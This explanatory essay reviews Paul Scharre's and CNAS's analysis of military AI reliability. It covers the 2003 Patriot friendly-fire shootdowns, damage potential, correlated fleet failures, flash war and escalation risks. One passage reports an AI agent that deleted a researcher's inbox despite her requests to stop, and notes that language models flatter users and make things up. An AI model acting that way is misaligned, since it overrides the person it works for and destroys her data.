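# Paul Scharre and the Center for a New American Security on the reliability of military AI

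## Paul Scharre, CNAS and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about autonomous weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. He has written two books for general readers, *Army of None* (2018), on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), on the competition between states over AI. He argues that machines that do well in expected conditions can fail badly in unfamiliar ones, and that in war an enemy will try to make them fail. Such failures could kill civilians or friendly troops, or turn a crisis into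 a war nobody chose. Scharre still wants armed forces to adopt AI, with more testing, human control over its use, and agreements between states.

Scharre (2016) made the case at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The paper came out of CNAS's Ethical Autonomy Project, and the MacArthur Foundation funded the research. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the arguments are Scharre's own. Despite the project's name, he left law and ethics aside. He assumed that an autonomous weapon could do its job lawfully in most conditions and asked only whether it would be safe to use.

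### The Pentagon's directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. It is meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Pentagon's list of possible causes included human error, coding mistakes, lost communications and enemy cyber attack.

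The directive was written mainly to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 wording, which Scharre quotes, defines these as uses of force that harm people or damage objects the human operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers civilian harm around a proper target if it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Fratricide, the mistaken killing of friendly forces, clearly qualifies. Scharre adds the less obvious case of a drone on patrol in a tense stand-off that destroys a real enemy radar when its commanders did not want to open fire.

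The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it again and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has been published. Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that haste would cost lives. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision cut testing short or weakened human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). One of the six questions his office published was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

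The directive's scope is also disputed. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition already covers software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them, yet people still read it as a rule about drones and missiles. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that the Pentagon is hurrying to put AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

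### Brittleness and the three types of control

Scharre's central technical idea is brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to work well in expected conditions and fail badly outside them. His everyday example is an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m., which does exactly what its owner set it to do but is useless. A more serious example is the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment. By Scharre's account, eight of the jets crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testers had not caught what crossing it would do to the software.

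Since people cannot foresee every such failure, Scharre asks who can stop one. He sorts systems into three types of control.

In semi-autonomous operation, often called "human in the loop", the machine does part of a task and then waits for a person's approval. The US C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, works this way. Its radars track the incoming round, and its software marks the sky around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. A person checks the target and presses a button before the system shoots.

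In supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the machine keeps acting unless a person stops it. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons with this mode when Scharre wrote, because a large salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots one at a time. The Patriot air defence system works this way in its automatic mode.

In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), nobody can intervene. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radars, and dives into one when it finds it. The crew that launches it knows roughly where enemy radars may be, but not which one the Harpy will hit. He contrasts it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars without further guidance. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only when aimed at a known or likely radar. Scharre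 classes it as semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen the target.

These labels describe the person's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, so even a thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous. Scharre's recurring example, the Patriot, was not built with modern machine learning either. Its automatic mode goes back to a system of the early 1970s.

### The Patriot before 2003

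John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a CNAS report with a preface by Scharre, he traced the trouble to the system's origins. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator halts it. The contractor's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to counter the opening missile salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would accept almost any risk. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

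Hawley's early studies supported the view that the engagement software was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. Starting in 1988, engineers upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to take part in every step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army was nonetheless pleased with the Patriot after the war, and gave it less experienced crews with less training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but, by his own account, had no effect.

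### The two shootdowns

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews were allowed to fire on such missiles in self-defence.

A separate safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), which lets a friendly aircraft identify itself to a friendly radar, should have caught the mistake but failed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who, by Scharre's account, had to approve the shot. The operator accepted the machine's classification and authorised the launch.

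A day later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. Electromagnetic interference, possibly caused by an unusual arrangement of radars, led a Patriot to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but he either did not know or forgot in the rush that the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

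The reason the missile then hit a fighter is less certain. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still could not explain it, and offered a possibility that Hawley had suggested to him. A year later Hawley presented that possibility as fact, saying that the missile had switched on its own seeker near its intended target, searched for a ballistic missile, found none and found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

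### Eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion were fratricides, a rate of 18 percent that Army investigators called "unacceptable". Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which cannot be quite right, since the system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and killed its crew. Scharre describes them as 11 engagements in total, which fits the events better.

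The same two losses look much rarer when compared with the number of flights. The Army deployed 60 Patriot batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for every shootdown. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which would put the rate at two per million or lower.

The rates measure different things. The 18 percent is the share of Patriot launches in which the target was friendly. A commander needs to know this before trusting the next launch, but 11 cases are very few, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The sortie figure is closer to a pilot's risk, but it makes the Patriot look safer than it was because it includes flights that may never have come within a battery's range.

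The two figures are also compatible because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered real targets, which has little to do with the Patriot's particular faults. With 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine other engagements, a mistake on one sortie in 20,500 is enough to make nearly a fifth of all engagements fratricides. Scharre takes this as a warning to anyone who buys weapons on the strength of test results. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friend, which sounds safe, would do so about 200 times over two million encounters.

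### Trust and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked in an email how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His email led to the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry, in which Hawley took part.

Much of what Hawley describes is automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. He blames the Army more than the operators. Commanders had told crews to trust the system without question, and they did. Training aimed at certifying people for the duty rota, and the Army's own board criticised it for "rote drills" in place of critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training makes operators as brittle as the software, able to cope only with cases they have met before. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in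 practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. Even a good crew will struggle, because people are bad at watching for a rare failure over long periods and understanding it immediately when it happens.

The Army responded by adding checks before a launch and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that it had not lengthened training substantially, that personnel rotation still moved operators on before they became proficient, and that the same kinds of mistake came back in tests whenever events didn't follow the script. He also faults the Pentagon for fully evaluating weapons so late in development that little can change. Hawley and Scharre both class the shootdowns as normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are rare but eventually inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.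 The political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead blames the way the military acquires software.

Hawley is a strong witness because he wrote his warning in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, and a warrant officer from the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything. But he is also looking back on an argument he lost at the time, in what he calls a mostly personal story. His account also does not independently confirm Scharre's, because Scharre consulted him for the 2016 paper and took the explanation of the F/A-18's loss from their correspondence. Hawley thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, and he warns that a crew that trusts the machine too little can also fail.

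### Was a human in the loop?

Scharre's 2016 paper is inconsistent about the F/A-18. His account of the shootdown says that the battery was in an auto-fire mode, not a semi-autonomous one. Later, when he argues that people serve as a fail-safe, he writes that humans were "in the loop for both engagements". By his own definitions, a human in the loop would mean that the machine should have waited for a person to approve the target. A battery that fires as soon as its launchers are ready is under supervised control at most. The launch did require a person to order the launchers to ready, but the man who gave that order did not know that he was ordering a shot.

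The operating mode in the Tornado case is not entirely clear either. Scharre says the battery was in semi-autonomous mode, but Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss the standby rule let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that at least some batteries were already using automatic mode.

Scharre uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that human control kept two accidents from becoming many, and that a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft. The F-16's narrow escape makes that plausible. But nobody prevented the first wrong shot in either shootdown, even where, on Scharre's account, the system had to wait for approval. People limited the damage afterwards, and the decisive step came from outside the batteries. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting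 Air Force permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of the fight, and the troops it protected were lucky that no more missiles came.

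## 2016 to 2018: why autonomous weapons can fail on a large scale

The Patriots stopped shooting at friendly aircraft in 2003 because people intervened. In his 2016 paper, Scharre asked how much worse an accident could get if nobody could intervene. He concluded that a fully autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that waits for human approval, but that each failure could do far more harm. His book *Army of None* brought the argument to a wide audience two years later. It won the 2019 Colby Award, and Bill Gates named it one of his top five books of 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute.

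### Damage potential

Scharre treats risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. He calls the consequences "damage potential", meaning the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

Scharre offers no formula for how these factors combine, but an invented example shows it. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, fires one every two minutes, and begins to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice and stop it, three missiles will hit friendly vehicles. With no supervisor, all eight will. If the drone has to wait for approval before each shot, it should hit at most one friendly vehicle, as long as the person who approved the shot realises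 what the missile hit.

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy are real, and the other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base afterwards. He assumes all four have the same sensor and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
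| HARM | To fire at one known or likely radar | One wrong target near the intended one, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Semi-autonomous drone | To approve each target the drone finds | One wrong target, after which the operator can refuse the rest |
| Harpy | To attack radars somewhere in a wide area | One wrong target per Harpy, and crews may be unable to recall those already in the air |
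| Fully autonomous drone | To send the drone into an area | Wrong targets until the missiles run out, possibly over thousands of miles |

These worst cases do not show that the fully autonomous drone would do more harm on average. If it hit eight wrong targets in each failure but failed a hundred times less often than the semi-autonomous drone, it would do less harm on average. Scharre accepts that removing the person may make failures rarer. He is more worried about what happens when a military owns a fleet of such drones.

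### Why identical weapons fail together

Copies of a weapon usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is usually present in all. As a hypothetical example, if 100 units each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, an average of one will fail per day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in 13 million. If all 100 instead share a single flaw, with a 1 percent chance each day that something triggers it in every unit, the average is still one failure per day, but the chance that all 100 fail at once is 1 percent.

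The second fleet would also look safer most of the time, because it would run without failure on 99 days out of 100, while the first would have at least one failure on about 63 days. A commander who judged them by their record over a few weeks might well choose the wrong one.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, because a shared flaw does nothing until something triggers it. The F-22s lost their computers at the same time because they crossed the date line together. Scharre argues that people are more varied, and that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He may overstate the difference, because the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system without question, which gave them a shared flaw too.

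Testing will not find every flaw. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though perhaps few would be dangerous. NASA removed every known error from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and fixing it took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

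### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Some accidents happen without any single serious fault. Scharre takes his main example from Charles Perrow, who based his theory of normal accidents on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Early on 28 March 1979, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. That stopped the chain reaction, but the core kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

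All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Each of these faults was minor. Perrow argues that they combined in a way the operators could not see, and too quickly for them to work out what was happening. He regards such accidents as inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off the next.

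The claim that accidents are "inevitable" is weaker than it sounds, because anything with a fixed chance of happening, however small, will happen eventually. Buyers need to know how often accidents will happen, but the theory gives no rate, and Scharre thinks that people are poor at estimating one. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

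Organisations can also make accidents much rarer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and in the next 40 years it lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre admires this record but doubts that other countries and other parts of the military could match it with autonomous weapons. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

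### What an enemy adds

Unlike a nuclear plant, where everyone wants the system to work safely, a weapon has to work while an enemy tries to make it fail. The enemy may hack its software or spoof its sensors with false data. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take remote control of the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. An enemy who knows how the weapon reacts can also exploit those reactions without breaking into it, which is called behavioural hacking. Operators need to be able to predict what their weapon will do, but that predictability can also help the enemy.

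Scharre thinks people have some natural protection against false orders. A soldier who hears an order over the radio to attack his own side will probably take it for a trick, but an autonomous weapon may simply carry it out. If the trick works on one weapon, it may work on every copy of it.

People in war are also short of information and time, as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was. *Army of None* opens with his story: "On the night of September 26, 1983, the world almost ended." According to AI and Faith's review of the book, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and feared American retaliation. Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles.

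Petrov knew the system was new and did not trust it. He also thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Scharre said in a December 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Petrov called the crews of the ground radars, who saw nothing. Petrov still put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches.

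The evidence doesn't fully support the book's opening line. In 2016 Scharre had acknowledged that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might have checked with the radar crews too. But Petrov did use knowledge from outside the warning system to reject its warning, and Scharre argued that a machine in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

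That argument is harder to make about a language model, which can discuss strategy and explain what is at stake. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this, Scharre replied that such a model might judge as well as Petrov, but asked how reliably it would do so. Nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack or a way to test a model in one. He would prefer a system trained to argue that an alarm is false, which would give the officer on duty a list of things to check.

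### The flash crash and "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, traders on the US stock market had less time to think than Petrov, who had a few minutes. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators at first traced it to one automated selling program, which took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours. In their account, high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and drove prices down.

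Outside researchers disputed the official explanation of the 2010 flash crash. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and the head of enforcement at one of the regulators said he was significantly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. If so, the crash was partly a case of behavioural hacking. Scharre concluded in 2016 that several causes had probably combined, and that automated trading had at least made things worse. Five years after the crash, investigators still could not agree how far it was an accident and how far an attack, and commanders might have to answer the same question while missiles were in the air.

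Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. Smaller crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 circuit breakers tripped. Scharre worries that war has no regulator who can stop both sides. If rival autonomous weapons reacted to each other in ways nobody expected, they could start a "flash war", in which fighting escalates faster than people can control.

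Unlike stock trades, physical weapons take time to reach their targets. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that even a highly automated exchange of missiles might take several hours, and that a ground invasion would take days at least. He expects it to be 30 or 40 years before battles become too fast for people to manage. The comparison with the stock market fits cyberattacks better, since some already take effect in seconds.

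### The human as fail-safe

Scharre's remedy is to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow. In the 2016 paper, he distinguishes three roles that people play in an attack. As essential operators they make the weapon work, as moral agents they judge whether the attack is justified, and as a fail-safe they can stop it.

An American F-15E crew filled all three roles during the Kosovo war in 1999. The weapons officer was guiding a bomb by remote control towards a reported radar in Serbia when the picture from the camera in its nose cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre thinks machines can take over the steering, often more accurately, but that the other two roles will be much harder to automate.

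Scharre's model is C-RAM, a base defence system designed after the Patriot shootdowns, whose operator must confirm each target. The software keeps fire away from friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the operator is there to handle situations the designers did not foresee. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because one wrong shot does not automatically lead to another. But he gives no accident record for C-RAM, so the example shows only that such a design is workable.

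A person cannot play this role once an enemy has jammed the link to a drone, so designers must choose what the drone does by itself. It could attack only targets a person has already approved, it could also defend itself, or it could do both and look for new targets. Scharre sees some value in limited self-defence but doubts that armed forces need to go further. Short-range links that resist jamming could let a person in a nearby aircraft approve targets.

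UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) expresses less confidence that a human operator will be enough. Scharre took part in the expert meeting that UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, held on the subject. The paper argues that automation can make the operator's job harder, since someone who has been out of the loop must quickly work out what the machine is doing before stepping in. Backups add complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. A commander may also prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon.

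The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, described in Scharre's paper, is a good example of the first problem. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally and the pilots recognised the faulty readings within 11 seconds, but they then stalled it and all 228 people aboard died. Scharre accepts that a person cannot prevent every accident and asks only that someone be able to stop the next one, a more modest position that the Patriot shootdowns support.

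Scharre's analogy with chess is out of date. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which people and computers play as teams, and for some years the teams beat computers playing alone. Scharre used these teams as a picture of future war, but added in a footnote that people were already no help in very fast games and would probably stop helping in slow ones. People no longer help in slow games either, and a person who overrules a top chess program usually makes its play worse. The case for a fail-safe can survive without the analogy, because chess has fixed rules and a complete view of the board, while a fail-safe is meant for situations that the weapon's designers did not expect.

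### Ding's objection

Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that researchers who study military accidents start too late, with what happened after a system entered service, although the mistakes that mattered were often made years earlier. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. The people who will use the system have little say until the end, when changes are expensive.

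Ding tests this on three accidents and one success. In the first accident, in 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had fought unsuccessfully for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Without it, crews had to work out the rate by comparing successive altitude readings, in their heads or on scratch pads.

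The second is the Patriot case. In the third, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls had confused the crew, and the Navy had bought them without consulting its own experts on control design. The success is the 2021 airlift from Kabul. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had developed the planning software in constant contact with its users, and when the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

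Ding is persuasive about the Tornado, which is a poor example of an accident that nobody could have foreseen. The trouble with identification was known, and testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, a fact for which Ding cites Scharre himself. Scharre also called the identification failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable in his 2016 paper.

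The F/A-18 is a better example. Ding concedes that normal accident theory fits this case best, because the interference behind it would have been hard to discover during development. He also accepts that bad purchasing is one reason armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. His evidence for the remedy comes from a single 17-day operation, and all his cases are American.

Scharre's main argument also holds if Ding is right about what causes failures. Damage potential depends on what happens after a failure, regardless of its cause. A known flaw that nobody paid to fix is in every copy of a weapon, just as a hidden flaw would be. Better purchasing would make failures rarer, and a person who can halt the weapon would still limit the harm from the rest.

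The Vincennes case is a bigger problem for Scharre's argument than Ding suggests. Petrov was right to reject his system's warning, but the Vincennes crew misread correct data. People can also fail, and poor displays make this more likely.

### The CNA report

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, seems at first to contradict Scharre more directly, because he judged the real risk behind common concerns about military AI to be low. Lewis wrote for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and is separate from CNAS.

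That verdict covers four fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It rests partly on the assumption that general AI, able to reason across many subjects as people do, was decades away if possible at all. That is much harder to assume in 2026. But Scharre's 2016 argument does not depend on any of the four fears.

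In the second half of the report, Lewis names what he calls "serious and immediate risks". Several are the same as Scharre's, including fratricide, the lack of an operator to override a mistake, and software that standard tests cannot fully check.

Lewis differs more over where human control should lie. He thinks people pay too much attention to the moment of firing, because commanders also control force through their plans, orders and the rules they set beforehand. In Afghanistan, the US-led coalition reduced the civilian casualties it caused partly by making decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. Commanders could likewise limit where and when an autonomous weapon operates, which would reduce its damage potential even if nobody could contact it after launch. The limits would have to be tight enough to contain failures that the planners had not thought of.

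## From 2019: how military AI accidents could escalate, and what states could do

In 2019 and 2020, a CNAS project held workshops on how military AI might affect relations between rival states. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew on them in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Scharre's earlier work was mainly about how much harm a failing weapon could do by itself. In the 2021 report, he and Horowitz considered how the other side might respond, and several of the dangers they described would exist even if every machine worked as designed.

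### Paths to escalation

Rival forces often meet without fighting, in places such as the South China Sea or the border between India and Pakistan. Horowitz and Scharre argue that leaders rely on the judgement of the people they send there, who can follow a vague order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system would follow its programmed rules even if they no longer made sense. It might fire when a sensible officer would have waited, even though it was not malfunctioning.

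Leaders who approve the rules also commit in advance to how an autonomous system will respond in a contested area, where nobody can foresee every encounter. A soldier can disregard an order that no longer fits the situation, which Horowitz and Scharre consider a safeguard.

Autonomous vehicles can keep operating without a radio link, but nobody can call them back while the link is down. A drone out of contact might go on attacking after a ceasefire, and the other side might take this as bad faith. Slow communications have caused the same problem with human troops. In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans before they heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

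A government whose forces come under fire also has to work out why. An autonomous system might have fired because its commanders wanted it to, because a rule applied in a way they never intended, or because it broke down. Its owner has a reason to call the attack an accident in all three cases, so the victim may not believe that explanation even when it is true.

Finally, war might become too fast for people to control. Chinese scholars have called this a battlefield "singularity", and some American writers call it "hyperwar". In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and those machines make faster decisions, even if they are bad ones. A country that kept people in charge might lose to one that did not, so both might give up control even if neither wanted to. Software that only advises commanders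 could have the same effect if they had no time to question its advice. Scharre thinks such a war is still decades away.

Drones have caused several international incidents, though people have so far contained them. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in June 2019, President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike. Leaders may accept the loss of a machine more easily than that of a crew. But Horowitz and Scharre point out that leaders who think fewer lives are at stake may also take more chances.

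### An invented case: a shot in disputed waters

Suppose country A sends an armed, uncrewed patrol boat to a reef that country B also claims. A's navy has programmed the boat to fire only if someone fires at it. A coastguard cutter from B fires a warning shot across the boat's bow. A human captain would probably recognise the warning, but the boat's software classifies it as an attack. The boat fires back and kills two sailors.

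| When | Who could stop the escalation | What might prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patrol | A's commanders, by keeping the boat unarmed or away from the reef | They did not think of warning shots |
| First seconds | A's supervisor, by overriding the boat | Jamming, or too little time |
| Next minutes | The cutter's captain, by withdrawing | Fear of a second attack |
| Next hours | A's leaders, by recalling the boat and explaining | No contact with the boat, or reluctance to admit a mistake |
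| Next days | B's leaders, by accepting the explanation | Public anger, or a belief that A ordered the attack |

Most of these opportunities come after the first shot, and war follows only if people on at least one side choose to escalate. The danger is much greater if B's vessel is autonomous too. There would then be no captain who could decide to withdraw, and several boats could exchange fire before anyone ashore understood what was happening.

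Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a "shoot-second" rule like the one in this example could be stable if every country adopted it. That depends on machines correctly detecting when they have been shot at. A boat that falsely reported an attack, as a Patriot did in 2003, could start a fight while following the rule.

### Can machines now follow vague orders?

Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI had "no ability to understand broad guidance", citing a critique of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Their claim is no longer true of AI in general. A current language model can explain what it means to defend a territorial claim without starting a war and apply that order to the reef. Given an accurate report of the encounter, it would probably recognise the warning shot. The claim still holds for boats and drones that run on fixed rules.

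The remaining worry is about reliability. A commander needs the model to judge correctly nearly every time, including when its sensors fail or an enemy feeds it false data. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, a CNAS essay from March 2026, Scharre writes that language models make things up, tell users what they want to hear and have hidden biases. He also describes an AI agent that deleted a Meta safety researcher's inbox despite her requests to stop.

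*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025 and tests factual knowledge, so it is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would handle a naval encounter.

A language model would also be harder to check in advance than fixed rules. A's navy can read its boat's rules before the patrol and even announce them to B, but it can only test a language model's future judgements in simulated crises. B would find it harder to tell whether anyone had intended the shot.

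### Why Scharre rejects the term "arms race"

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that countries were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race. He used the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals push each other into abnormally fast increases in military spending. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the US spent $5 billion on military AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Even doubling that amount would have raised total defence spending by less than 1 percent.

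That argument is weaker now. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the Pentagon's rush into AI, reports that the US defence budget grew by more than 13 percent in fiscal year 2026, to $1 trillion. That growth alone still does not meet Wallace's definition, because a rival's spending would also have to be rising abnormally fast, and AI accounts for only part of the US increase.

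Scharre also had a practical objection to the term. He feared that talk of an arms race would encourage a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country fields poorly tested AI because it expects its rivals to do so first. This is an example of a security dilemma, where one state's attempt to make itself safer makes others feel less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off.

Scharre's main evidence that armed forces skip tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush a step it shouldn't. The F-35 took 25 years from first concept to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first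 test flight.

But the Osprey's manager blamed a funding deadline, not fear of a foreign rival. The case is good evidence that armed forces cut corners under pressure, but it does little to show that competition between states is the cause.

### The Pentagon's testing cuts and its case for speed

The Pentagon's recent policy is a better test of Scharre's fear. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees the testing of major weapons to be cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

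A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. That was nearly four programmes for each of the 46 people Hegseth had allowed. The office's staff said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These findings cover all weapons, not only those that use AI.

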